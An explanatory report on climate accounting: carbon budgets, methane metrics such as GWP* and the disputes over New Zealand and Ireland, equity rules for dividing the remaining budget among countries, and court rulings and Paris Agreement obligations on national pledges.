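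Feedbacks could reduce both budgets. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2026) describes a January 2026 study that added wildfires and abrupt permafrost thaw, in which frozen ground collapses instead of melting gradually, to an Earth system model. The two processes lowered the 1.5°C budget by 25% and the 2°C budget by 17%. Applied to Forster and colleagues' figures, those percentages would mean a loss of about 33 billion tons for 1.5°C and 180 billion for 2°C, far more than the 7 billion in the worked example. These estimates are rough, since the study measured the effect against models without these processes.

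Forests grow faster when the air contains more CO2. Governments count this extra growth on managed land as a removal in their national inventories, while the scientists who calculate carbon budgets count it as part of the natural uptake already included in the slope. Forster and colleagues find that, over the past decade, land use removed 3.8 billion tons a year according to the inventories but emitted about 5 billion according to the scientific estimate. A government that compared its inventory with a share of the carbon budget would therefore count the extra growth twice, and its share would seem to last longer than it does.

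### A check against UNEP's rule of thumb

Every five years of emissions at the current level adds around 200 billion tons of CO2 and raises peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary of its 2026 *Emissions Gap Report*, which the blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reposted.

The slope gives nearly the same answer. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tons, 200 billion tons of CO2 causes 0.09°C of warming, or 0.05–0.13°C across the IPCC's likely range for the slope. It would take about 220 billion tons to add 0.1°C from CO2 alone. In Forster and colleagues' table, each 0.1°C between 1.5°C and 2°C adds only about 185 billion tons to the budget, because the scenarios for higher limits also include more warming from other gases. UNEP's round number falls between these two figures.

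A five-year round of national pledges that leaves emissions where they are therefore costs about a tenth of a degree.

### When the budget runs out

Once the world has used up a carbon budget, any further emissions add to the CO2 that people would have to take back out of the air to return to the temperature limit. The climate does not change suddenly when the budget runs out. If the world emits 42 billion tons a year for ten years from the start of 2026, it will have emitted 420 billion tons against a 1.5°C budget of 130 billion, leaving the budget at minus 290 billion. Returning to 1.5°C would then require people to remove about 290 billion tons more than they emit.

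UNEP now expects a result of about this size even with very rapid cuts. In its lowest remaining pathway, global greenhouse gas emissions fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Warming then has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C, and around a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return depends on removing roughly 320 billion tons of CO2 over the century. Based on the warming caused by each ton of CO2, a net removal of that size would lower the temperature by about 0.14°C.

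Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 320 billion tons comes to more than 4 billion a year. New and replanted forests currently absorb about 2.2 billion tons a year, as Friedlingstein reports, but deforestation and other land use release more than that. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, removed 2 million tons in 2025, less than half an hour of fossil-fuel emissions. UNEP says it is uncertain whether CO2 can be removed on the required scale, but given these figures it seems unlikely.

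The calculation also assumes that removing a ton cools the planet by as much as emitting a ton warmed it. Forster and colleagues consider this reasonable if the world goes only slightly over the budget. In some models the assumption holds less well for larger amounts, so the further emissions exceed the budget, the less likely it is that removing the excess would bring the temperature back to the limit.

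## Counting different gases in one unit

The carbon budget covers only CO2, but a national pledge usually combines several greenhouse gases into one total. To add them, governments convert each gas into CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would have the same effect. A common unit lets a country choose between cutting methane from its farms and CO2 from its power stations, and lets outsiders compare countries' totals. But methane's CO2 equivalent depends on the period over which the effects are compared, because methane traps far more heat than CO2 and then breaks down in about 12 years. A ton of methane emitted today will have a large effect in 2040 and very little in 2120, while a ton of CO2 will matter in both years.

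### Global warming potentials

The usual conversion factor is the global warming potential, or GWP. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, define it by comparing two releases of equal mass, one of the gas and one of CO2. For each release, scientists add up the extra heat it traps over a chosen number of years, then divide:

GWP = heat trapped by one ton of the gas ÷ heat trapped by one ton of CO2, both summed over the same period

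The latest values come from the IPCC's *AR6 Table 7.SM.7* (2021).

| Gas | Lifetime | GWP over 20 years | GWP over 100 years | GWP over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 12 years | 81.2 | 27.9 | 8.0 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 years | 273 | 273 | 130 |

Methane's factor is lower over 100 years than over 20, mainly because CO2 goes on trapping heat. A ton of methane does about 80% of its 100-year heating in the first 20 years, while a ton of CO2 does only 27%. Nitrous oxide lasts long enough that its factor is the same over both periods.

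There is no physical reason to prefer a 100-year horizon. When the IPCC introduced GWP in 1990, it offered 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates with no special significance, and governments later chose 100 for the Kyoto Protocol. IPCC authors told the UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) that the 100-year factor fits a discount rate of 3–5%, meaning that each year of delay makes damage count for 3–5% less. They said the 20-year factor implies a rate above 10%, at which damage 20 years away counts for less than 15% of the same damage today. Depending on the method, estimates of methane's weight against CO2 range from 4 to 200, though most lie between 10 and 80, according to *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons* (2021).

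The CMA requires parties to report using the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, which are 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide (UNFCCC, *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases*, 2022). Parties may also report totals in another metric, but only as a supplement, and they will discuss the subject again in 2027. Pledges have used values from different IPCC reports, and a delegate complained about this at the 2023 workshop. The IPCC authors replied that the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the values. *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021) gives that uncertainty as plus or minus 11 for methane.

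### GWP*: counting the change in methane

Steady CO2 emissions keep adding to warming, but the warming from steady methane emissions mostly levels off, because old methane soon breaks down as fast as new methane is emitted. A lasting increase in the rate of methane emissions therefore has a similar effect to a single release of CO2, since both raise the temperature and keep it higher.

A group centered on the Oxford physicist Myles Allen built an alternative metric, GWP*, on this resemblance. In its first version, an extra ton of methane a year equaled a one-off release of 100 × 28 = 2,800 tons of CO2, spread over 20 years. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, found that this slightly understated the warming from past increases. The deep ocean takes centuries to adjust, so even steady methane adds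 a little warming for a long time. They gave the change in emissions three-quarters of the weight and the current level one-quarter. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, then rescaled the result by 13%, which gives the current formula:

CO2-warming-equivalent emissions = 128 × methane this year − 120 × methane 20 years ago

The first term represents methane's strong early effect, and the second represents the part of that effect that has faded after 20 years. The result is zero when methane emissions are at 120/128 of their level 20 years earlier, a fall of 6.25%, or about 0.3% a year.

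### One herd under three metrics

One example is a herd of cattle that has emitted 100 tons of methane a year for decades and continues to do so. The table shows its yearly emissions converted to tons of CO2 under each metric, followed by those of three other herds.

| Methane 20 years ago and now (tons a year) | GWP100 | GWP20 | GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 100 | 2,800 | 8,100 | 800 |
| 0, then 100 | 2,800 | 8,100 | 12,800 |
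| 100, then 93.75 | 2,625 | 7,594 | 0 |
| 100, then 70 | 1,960 | 5,670 | −3,040 |

Suppose the country has promised net-zero emissions. Under GWP100, it has to remove 2,800 tons of CO2 from the air every year for as long as the herd stays the same size. Under GWP20, the figure nearly triples. Under GWP*, it has to remove 800 tons a year, or it can cut the herd's methane by about 6% over 20 years and remove nothing. A larger cut would give it a credit to offset CO2 from cars.

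GWP* is a much better guide than GWP100 to warming from now on. In *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer, Dwyer (2025) quotes the IPCC's finding that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3–4 and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4–5 over the first 20 years. The herds in the table show the same errors. GWP100 gives 2,800 tons for each herd, while GWP* gives 800 for the steady herd and 12,800 for the new one.

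The temperature after net zero also depends on the metric. If the world reached net zero as measured by GWP100, it would be removing CO2 to balance methane that was no longer adding much warming, so temperatures would slowly fall. At net zero as measured by GWP*, they would stay about level. Those who read Article 2 as requiring a return to 1.5°C rely on the balance of emissions and removals in Article 4.1 to bring the temperature down, so their argument works only if that balance is measured by GWP100 or a similar metric.

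The IPCC authors at the 2023 workshop distinguished two ways to measure the herd's warming. Compared with today's temperature, a steady herd causes almost no "additional" warming. Compared with a world without the herd, it causes substantial "marginal" warming, which would fade within decades if the methane stopped. Methane from all human sources accounts for about 0.5°C of warming so far. Scientists can calculate both additional and marginal warming, but a government has to decide which one it should be responsible for.

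### New Zealand and Ireland

New Zealand's farms produce about half of its greenhouse gas emissions, and its climate law sets a separate target for methane from living sources. The original target was a cut of 10% by 2030 and 24–47% by 2050, from 2017 levels. In late 2024 the Climate Change Commission advised raising the lower end for 2050 to 35%. The government had meanwhile asked a separate panel what cut would produce "no additional warming", and the panel answered 14–24%, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). Parliament made that range law in December 2025 through the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025). The same changes ended a requirement that the country's emissions trading settings accord with its NDC, according to *New methane target set in Parliament* by RMLA, an association of environmental lawyers.

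The panel did not use GWP*. Its minimum cut of 14% is about 0.45% a year, stricter than the formula's 0.3%, perhaps because each remaining ton of methane traps more heat as the world's total falls. Even so, a modest decline is enough to meet it. Xinhua's *New Zealand projected to miss 2050 net-zero climate target* (2026) reports official projections that the country's methane will be only 5% below the 2017 level by 2030, half the cut targeted for that year. That is about 0.4% a year. If New Zealand kept to that pace for 20 years, its methane would count as slightly less than zero under GWP*, even though the same pace achieves only half the cut targeted for 2030.

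Greenpeace's *NZ's controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) warns that 10 billion tons of emissions would go uncounted this decade if the ten largest meat and dairy exporters followed New Zealand. The estimate, from research that Greenpeace commissioned, seems to assume that these countries would replace GWP100 in their accounts, which the reporting rule forbids. The more likely danger is that they would keep using GWP100 in their accounts but set weaker targets.

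A 2021 Irish law commits the country to a "climate-neutral" economy by 2050, but the meaning of that term is disputed. An official advisory council interpreted it as "temperature neutrality", or no additional warming. On that basis, according to University College Cork, the council proposed limits of 160 million tons of CO2e for 2031–2035 and 120 million for 2036–2040. Business Today's *Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules* (2026) reports that researchers estimate the approach could allow an extra 9 million tons in the first period. In January 2026 the government put off adopting the limits, saying they needed further work, according to The Irish Times' *Climate action plan delayed for second year* (2026). In May, observers expected a decision by the summer.

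At the 2023 workshop, the IPCC authors had warned against this kind of change. A government that keeps a target such as net zero but measures it with a different metric changes the climate result, possibly without meaning to.

### Does "no additional warming" reward past emitters?

Allen defends the idea by comparing methane with CO2. He told Dwyer that people call a country climate-neutral once its CO2 emissions reach zero, even though its past CO2 is still warming the planet. A herd whose methane falls by 3% a decade has the same effect on temperature, so it seems inconsistent not to call it climate-neutral too. Allen also thinks that governments, not scientists, must decide whether farmers should undo past warming. In The Irish Times' *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025), he called the older metric "a dodgy speedometer" and supported separate targets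 for the two gases.

The comparison works for temperature but much less well for responsibility. A country with zero CO2 emissions could lower the temperature only by removing CO2 from the air, while the owner of a steady herd is still emitting methane and could lower it by emitting less.

Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, make the best-known objection to GWP*. It measures each country against its own past, so a country with high methane emissions can continue at nearly the same level, while a poor country that adds its first large herds is penalized heavily. Philosophers and lawyers call this "grandfathering", and most consider it unfair. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper, in tons of CO2e of methane per person in 2015. The paper used the first version of GWP*, so the last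 column shows its figures recalculated with the current formula.

| Country | GWP100 | GWP*, first version | GWP*, current formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 | About 3.1 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 | About −0.9 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 | About 2.2 |

The newer formula removes the oddest result, in which New Zealand ranked below China. But it still gives Ireland a credit, even though Ireland emits more than twice as much methane per person as China. Rogelj and Schleussner conclude that GWP* should be used only at the global level. They also show that a country could compare its methane emissions with an equal per-person share of a global total instead of with its own past emissions, which would keep the physical basis of GWP* without grandfathering past emissions.

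In May 2026, 42 scientists and academics backed this objection by signing University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026). They accept that the methods are legitimate science but say that targets based on them entrench "historical privilege", as quoted in Agriland's *Scientists express ‘concern’ about ‘misuse of new approaches to methane’*.

Both camps agree that emission targets should show the contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases separately. Allen, Rogelj, Schleussner and 30 others proposed this in *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022). With separate figures, anyone could work out the warming from a pledge without relying on a conversion factor. This would not end the argument about fairness. New Zealand already had a separate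 methane target, and the dispute there was over how large the cut should be.

### Base years, baselines, intensity and forests

Even when two countries use the same metric, their percentages may not be comparable. Imagine a country that emitted 100 million tons of CO2e in 1990 and 130 million in 2005, and intends to emit 90 million in 2035. Its forests absorb another 20 million tons every year, its economy will double between 2005 and 2035, and its officials forecast emissions of 150 million tons in 2035 without new policies. It could describe the same plan in any of these ways:

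| Form of the pledge for 2035 | Promised cut |
|---|---|
| Below 1990 emissions | 10% |
| Below 2005 emissions | 31% |
| Below 2005, counting forests in both years | 36% |
| Below forecast emissions for 2035 | 40% |
| Below 2005, counting forests only in 2035 | 46% |
| Below 2005, per unit of GDP | 65% |

A government has an incentive to choose the year its emissions peaked as its base year. The choice is harmless if the government publishes its emissions for that year, because anyone can then convert the percentage into tons. Later revisions to the inventory can still change the target in tons. If a country that pledged a 31% cut from 2005 levels revised its 2005 emissions to 140 million tons, the pledge would allow it to emit about 97 million.

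When a government pledges a cut below a projected baseline, the emissions it can still release depend on the forecast. A 40% cut allows 90 million tons if the forecast is 150 million, but 108 million if the forecast is 180 million. Once policies change, nobody can check the forecast against actual emissions. Some governments fix the forecast when they pledge, while others reserve the right to update it.

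An intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of GDP, suits a fast-growing country that cannot predict its growth, but it doesn't cap total emissions. If the economy tripled instead of doubling, the country could meet its 65% target while emitting 135 million tons, more than in 2005.

**Forests and land use.** Leaving forests out of the base year but counting them in the target year adds 15 percentage points to the emissions cut shown in the table, even though the forests absorb no more CO2 than before. Consistent accounting would still not fix the double counting of forest growth against the carbon budget. Forest removals are also less secure than cuts in fossil fuel use, because a fire can return the carbon to the air within days.

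## Dividing the carbon budget among countries

Judging whether a country's pledge is large enough requires deciding how much of the remaining carbon budget that country may use. This amount, its fair share, depends on the principle of equity applied, and the Paris Agreement does not choose one. Researchers have proposed many formulas, which give widely different results.

An invented world of three countries shows how far. It has 400 billion tons of CO2 left to emit.

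| Country | People | CO2 emissions per year | Past CO2 emissions | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 15 billion tons | 900 billion tons | $60,000 |
| B | 2 billion | 18 billion tons | 600 billion tons | $15,000 |
| C | 5 billion | 7 billion tons | 300 billion tons | $5,000 |

### Six ways to share 400 billion tons

The simplest rule gives every person an equal share of the budget, on the ground that nobody owns the atmosphere, so each country's share is proportional to its population. That comes to 50 tons a person, or 50 billion tons for A, 100 billion for B and 250 billion for C. At its present rate, A would use up its share in just over three years and C in almost 36. C could object that the rule leaves out the 900 billion tons A has already emitted.

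A and B would do better under grandfathering, which multiplies the budget by each country's share of current emissions. A would get 150 billion tons, B 180 billion and C 70 billion. Supporters argue that the homes, factories and power stations that produce today's emissions can't be replaced quickly. But each person in A would get 150 tons and each person in C only 14, because people in A already emit more. Governments can also adopt this rule without naming it. If every country cuts its emissions by the same percentage, each keeps its current share.

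Historical responsibility counts past emissions too. In its most common form, everyone has an equal claim to all the CO2 that people can ever emit within the limit:

share = (world's past emissions + remaining budget) × fraction of world population − country's own past emissions

Past emissions of 1,800 billion tons plus the remaining 400 billion come to 2,200 billion, or 275 tons a person. A is entitled to 275 billion tons and has emitted 900 billion, so its share of the remaining budget is minus 625 billion. B's share is minus 50 billion and C's is plus 1,075 billion. A would have to take CO2 out of the air or pay other countries to emit less.

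People in A might reply that they are not to blame for what their great-grandparents did before anyone understood the harm. Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement*, therefore ran their calculations from both 1850 and 1990, the year of the first IPCC report. Starting in 1990 leaves out about 58% of all emissions up to 2019, according to an IPCC finding cited by the International Court of Justice. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for people who still live off the wealth those emissions produced.

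The ability-to-pay principle assigns the largest effort to the countries that can bear it most easily. One simple version divides each country's population by its income per person and shares the budget in proportion to the results. A gets 6 billion tons, B 46 billion and C 348 billion. This takes no account of who caused the problem, so it treats a country that grew rich on hydropower like one that grew rich on coal. The formula is also arbitrary, since the principle doesn't imply that twice the income should mean half the allowance.

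Under gradual convergence, countries start from their current shares and move to equal shares per person by an agreed date:

share of world emissions in year t = current share × (1 − t/T) + fraction of world population × t/T

Here T is the number of years the move takes. Suppose world emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 20 years, which uses exactly 400 billion tons. If T is 10, A gets 92 billion tons, B 133 billion and C 175 billion. If T is 20, they get 117, 153 and 130 billion. The rule gives high emitters time to adjust, but the more time they get, the smaller C's budget is. If the convergence date is late enough, the result is little different from grandfathering.

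Mixed rules combine several principles. The best known is Greenhouse Development Rights, which the research groups EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute developed in the 2000s. It protects people below a "development threshold", originally about $7,500 a year, from having to pay for climate action. It then divides the required cuts, instead of the budget:

country's duty = world's required cut × average of (share of responsibility, share of capacity)

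Responsibility means past emissions, and capacity means income above the threshold. The full method uses the distribution of income within each country, so that rich people in poor countries count. Using only the averages in the table, A would be responsible for 64% of the world's cuts, B for 28% and C for 8%. If the world had to cut 30 billion tons a year, A would be responsible for 19 billion. It emits only 15 billion, so it would have to finance the other 4 billion in cuts abroad.

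The method has many adjustable parts, including the threshold, the start date, the weights and the forecast of emissions without new policies. A government that dislikes the result can dispute any of them. Li and colleagues cite critics who say other mixed formulas have a worse problem, because they combine contradictory principles, such as a decent minimum standard of living and grandfathering.

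| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Current shares | 150 | 180 | 70 |
| Convergence over 10 years | 92 | 133 | 175 |
| Ability to pay | 6 | 46 | 348 |
| Equal cumulative shares | −625 | −50 | 1,075 |

Each row adds up to 400 billion tons. But if each country uses the rule in the table that gives it the most, A claims 150 billion tons, B 180 billion and C 1,075 billion. These claims total 1,405 billion tons, three and a half times the budget, and each government can cite a principle that somebody defends.

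Economists treat dividing the carbon budget as a bankruptcy problem, with the budget as the estate and the countries as creditors. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies rules that guarantee every claimant a minimum and divide the rest in proportion to the claims still unmet. Purely proportional division would give A 43 billion tons, B 51 billion and C 306 billion. It would reward exaggeration, since A could raise its share to 77 billion by doubling its claim. The paper suggests using countries' projected emissions as their claims, which would give governments a reason to overestimate them. A bankruptcy court can examine creditors' claims and impose a settlement, but the Paris Agreement has no equivalent.

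### Shares for real countries

The first two columns below use two of the rules to divide the 860 billion tons that give a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. These are rough figures based on each economy's approximate share of world population and of fossil CO2 emissions in 2024. The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who count all greenhouse gases and use a 1.5°C limit.

| | Equal per person (billion tons) | Current shares (billion tons) | Left in 2021 of a share that counts emissions since 1850 |
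|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 110 | Below zero |
| European Union | 45 | 55 | Below zero |
| China | 150 | 275 | Slightly below zero |
| India | 155 | 70 | 77% |

The choice of rule affects the European Union's share much less than the United States' share, unless the rule counts historical emissions. China's share nearly doubles under grandfathering, while India's falls by more than half.

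In their central case, Li and colleagues divide the total warming allowed between 1850 and 2050 equally per person and subtract the warming each country has already caused. In other versions, they adjust the shares for government borrowing costs, GDP per person or past income from fossil fuel sales. They cap the adjustments to avoid extreme results, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. Between 84 and 90 countries, depending on the version, had used up their 1.5°C share by 2021. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were among the first. South Korea had 52% of its share left in 1990 and none by 2006.

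No plausible adjustment to these versions would reverse the results for the United States and India. But China's share ran out only in 2021, so a somewhat different start date or method could show the country either within its share or over it.

Li and colleagues then compared these shares with the deepest domestic cuts in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios. Even on those paths, the United States and the European Union would exceed their shares, because they had nothing left to emit at the start. India's share is about ten times what it would emit on its path. If rich countries accept such a rule, they can't comply through cuts at home alone and would have to pay for cuts elsewhere. Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, put the resulting flow of money at $0.5–7.4 trillion in 2030, a range too wide to budget from. They also find that the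 choice of equity principle has a large effect on a country's allowance in the short run, but that the temperature target and assumptions about other gases matter more in the long run.

Grandfathering can also enter through the shape of an emissions path. Most studies draw a line from a country's present emissions down to its fair level. Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, show that such paths reward past inaction, and that the reward grows with each update. In the invented world, such a path lets A begin at 15 billion tons a year. If A makes no cuts for five years, the next study starts it at 15 billion again. Equal shares applied at once would start A at 5 billion, and it would have to finance cuts abroad to cover the difference. An earlier version, *Effects of emissions allocations and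 ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, 2023), attributed most of the global shortfall in ambition to the targets of the G7 countries, Russia and China.

### Excluding grandfathering

Dekker and colleagues warn that the variety of formulas invites cherry-picking. One remedy is to exclude rules that have no basis in law or ethics. Li and colleagues draw their principles from treaties and international environmental law, and exclude grandfathering because scholars of climate equity do not accept it as a basis for fair shares.

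*Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg, van Soest and colleagues, 2019) compared fair-share budgets with "cost-optimal" ones, in which a model makes cuts wherever they are cheapest. For developed countries, every fair-share rule except grandfathering gave a smaller budget than the cost-optimal one. A developed country that meets a cost-optimal target at home has therefore probably not done its fair share.

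Excluding current shares and convergence would settle less than supporters might hope. In the invented world, A's best claim would fall from 150 billion tons to 50 billion, and B's from 180 billion to 100 billion. Claims would still total 1,225 billion tons, because most of the excess comes from C's claim to compensation for the past. A and C would still have to agree on whether A's share is 50 billion tons or minus 625 billion, and most people consider the principles behind both figures respectable.

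### Fair shares of an empty budget

The 1.5°C budget is almost gone, which makes some of these rules useless. If the invented world had nothing left to emit, equal shares per person and grandfathering would both give every country zero. Equal cumulative shares would still give each country a different budget: minus 675 billion tons for A, minus 150 billion for B and plus 825 billion for C. Only a rule that counts past emissions can be used to decide which countries should clean up.

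In *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility*, Pelz, Ganti and colleagues (2025) start with a region's equal per-person share of the 1.5°C carbon budget from 1990. They subtract what the region has emitted since then and what it will emit before reaching net-zero CO2. Any shortfall is the region's "net-zero carbon debt". They reject choosing a higher temperature limit to create a new budget, because it would harm vulnerable people most.

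On a typical path to net zero by 2050, North America would owe about 201 billion tons and Eastern Asia, which includes China, about 101 billion. Europe and the Middle East also end up in debt no matter when they reach net zero. Latin America ends up in debt only if it reaches net zero in 2050 or later, while Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia stay in credit all century. Pelz and colleagues found the same grouping under every sharing rule they tried, although the amounts changed.

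People who are now young would bear most of the burden of these debts. If governments kept all their pledges, the developed countries of Asia and the Pacific would have to remove 5.1 tons of CO2 per person every year until 2100, compared with the 9.5 tons per person they emitted in 2022. A country's debt also depends on a forecast, so its government could make the debt look smaller by announcing an earlier net-zero date.

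### Why governments have refused a formula

Any formula would leave some large emitter with little or no remaining budget, and that emitter could block it under the CMA's consensus rule. Counting historical emissions would put the United States far over its share and leave China with almost nothing, while ignoring them would leave India without compensation for having emitted so little.

The biggest emitters also defend on principle the freedom to set their own pledges. Rajamani quotes their submissions to the International Court of Justice, in which China called nationally determined action the "principal approach" to climate change and the United States argued that the Court should treat this approach as reasonable because nearly all states had chosen it. Parties have discussed guidance on the features of pledges for over a decade, but some oppose even that because it would constrain their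 choice.

Their refusal is partly justified, since self-set pledges helped bring nearly every country into the Agreement. But such pledges also let each government call its pledge fair by a standard it chose.

### Courts apply equity without a formula

The International Court of Justice has come closest to saying what should determine each country's share. In its 2025 opinion, the Court said that common but differentiated responsibilities require an equitable distribution of burdens, taking into account states' historical and current emissions, their capabilities and their national circumstances, including economic and social development. It placed rich countries that have emitted heavily at one end of a spectrum and the least developed countries at the other. Between them are countries that have developed quickly since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and can afford to act.

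These criteria support historical responsibility and ability to pay. They don't mention equal shares per person. They offer little support for grandfathering, because they treat a country's current emissions as a reason for it to do more, although a country that depends on coal could appeal to its "national circumstances". The Court also held that the "polluter pays" principle is not part of the applicable law, because none of the climate treaties contains it. Li and colleagues use that principle by name, but the Court reaches much the same result by including historical emissions.

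The Court did not assign weights to the criteria, and it said that equity guides the interpretation of law but does not replace it. Rajamani notes that for national pledges, the Court used a shorter list that omits current emissions and capabilities. It also used differentiation only to vary how much diligence it expects of each state, not as a separate requirement for what a pledge contains. Rajamani thinks the opinion resolves the old dispute over historical emissions in theory but not in practice.

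In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women that had sued Switzerland over its climate policy. The court based its ruling on the right to private and family life. It held that states must set a timeline for carbon neutrality with binding intermediate targets, and show whether they are meeting those targets. They must also quantify the limits on their future emissions, by a carbon budget or some other method. The judgment doesn't say how to calculate a fair limit. Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt, writing in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), say it offers little guidance on whether a particular target is adequate.

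The Hague District Court (2026) had to deal with that gap in January 2026. Greenpeace had sued the Netherlands on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a low-lying Caribbean island of about 26,000 inhabitants that is part of the country. It argued that the Netherlands could use at most an equal per-person share of the 1.5°C budget, and asked for net-zero emissions within Dutch territory by 2040. The government replied that the Paris Agreement sets no targets for individual countries and that it was already doing more than many others.

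The judges did not impose the equal per-person rule. They accepted that rich countries must do more than the minimum, but said a state can do so by helping other countries instead of cutting faster at home. They described grandfathering as controversial though not prohibited, and counted it against the government. The Dutch finance ministry had warned in 2023 that the country would exceed its remaining carbon budget within two years. The government had not adequately disputed that its policy allowed emissions per person well above the global average budget. It had also failed to explain why this was equitable or to quantify how much the Netherlands could still emit.

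The court used equal shares per person as a reference point and required a government that departs from it to explain why. A government that relies on grandfathering will find even this modest test hard to pass. The court was less careful with its own minimum, holding that developed countries must cut emissions by at least 43% between 2019 and 2030, the figure that the parties had endorsed for the whole world. De Jong and van Asselt doubt that this creates a legal duty for individual countries. It is also an odd minimum for a fair share, because applying the global percentage to every country is grandfathering.

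The court ordered the government to put binding interim targets into law within 18 months, by late July 2027, and to make the country's remaining emission allowance transparent. It did not say how large the targets should be. If Greenpeace challenges the new targets, judges can find them insufficient, but de Jong and van Asselt point out that the judges cannot order a specific cut, because the court dismissed that part of the claim.

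## What the law requires of a national pledge

No treaty or court has fixed how much CO2 each country may emit, so governments set their own targets in their climate pledges. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement still governs when they must pledge, what they must explain and, to an extent that lawyers dispute, how much they must promise.

### The duties in Article 4

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A builder who promises a finished house owes a result. A doctor owes careful treatment but not a cure, which is an obligation of conduct. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice sorted the main duties in Article 4 this way:

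| Provision | What each party must do | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence | Prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC that it "intends to achieve" | Result |
| 4.2, second sentence | Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the NDC | Conduct |
| 4.9 | Communicate an NDC every five years | Result |
| 4.12 | Enter the NDC in a public registry | Result |
| 4.13 | Account for the NDC without counting any cut twice | Result |

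Article 4.3, on how ambitious a pledge has to be, is the disputed one.

A government that submits no NDC is in breach, even if its ministries worked hard on one. According to Rajamani, the Agreement's compliance committee had taken up the cases of 171 parties for this reason by April 2025.

The Court held that the second sentence of Article 4.2 creates a binding duty, although some states had argued that it creates none. The duty is to make best efforts to meet the target, so missing it is not in itself a breach. A government has to adopt measures that are reasonably capable of meeting its target, which may include laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them. The duty extends to what private companies do.

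Suppose two countries each promise to cut emissions by 30% but achieve only 20%. The first enforced a carbon tax, but a long drought emptied its hydropower reservoirs and it had to burn gas instead. The second announced its target and passed no laws. Only the second is likely to have breached Article 4.2. By the same logic, a country with no climate policy that hit its target because of a recession could also be in breach.

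The United States has left the Agreement, so Article 4 no longer binds it. But the Court held that general international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state outside the treaty may meet that duty by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies are good enough.

Article 4.8 requires governments to explain their pledges. For the first NDCs, they had a short list of items to cover, including the base year, the period, the methods for estimating emissions and why they considered their pledges fair. Decision 4/CMA.1 (UNFCCC, 2018) contains much more detailed rules (see the World Resources Institute's guide, *2.1. Technical Details*).

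But a party has to supply each item only "as applicable" to its NDC. A government that pledges to build wind farms, rather than to cut emissions by a percentage, can treat the questions about base-year emissions as not applicable. Vaguer pledges may therefore need less explanation. Each government also explains in its own words why its pledge is fair and ambitious. Rajamani and colleagues reviewed these explanations in 2021 and found that governments used the indicators in self-serving ways.

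### What a country still chooses

Under Article 4.4, developed countries "should" adopt absolute targets for their whole economies, and developing countries are encouraged to move toward such targets over time. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, so each country still chooses the form of its pledge. By late 2023, 94% of parties with new or updated NDCs had a numerical target and 80% had one for the whole economy, according to Rajamani.

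Of the types of target a country can pledge, a cap in tons gives the most certainty about emissions, but it does not prove effort. If a country's emissions are likely to fall by 25% anyway as old factories close, a promise to cut them by 20% requires no effort. Intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of GDP, and cuts below a forecast suit fast-growing countries, though they leave the final tonnage open. Some governments instead promise policies, such as installing a certain amount of solar power, because they can control what they build more easily than total emissions. Such a country can keep its promise and still build coal plants.

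**Sectors and gases.** A government may have good data for its power stations but almost none for its farms and forests, which gives it a reason to leave the farms out of its target, since nobody could check a number for them. But emissions outside the target can grow freely. A country that promises to cut only CO2 can switch from coal to gas and report success even if its pipelines leak methane, because the target doesn't count methane.

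A country can pledge to limit its emissions in a single year or its total emissions over several years. A single-year target is easy to explain and to compare with the emissions paths that scientists publish, but it doesn't limit emissions in the years before. Say a country emits 100 million tons in 2030 and promises 70 million in 2035. If it cuts steadily, it emits 410 million tons over the five years from 2031. If it waits until the last year, it emits 470 million and still meets its target. A multi-year target of 410 million tons would rule out that delay. It would also keep the country's success from depending on one mild winter or economic slump, but it requires good emissions data for every year.

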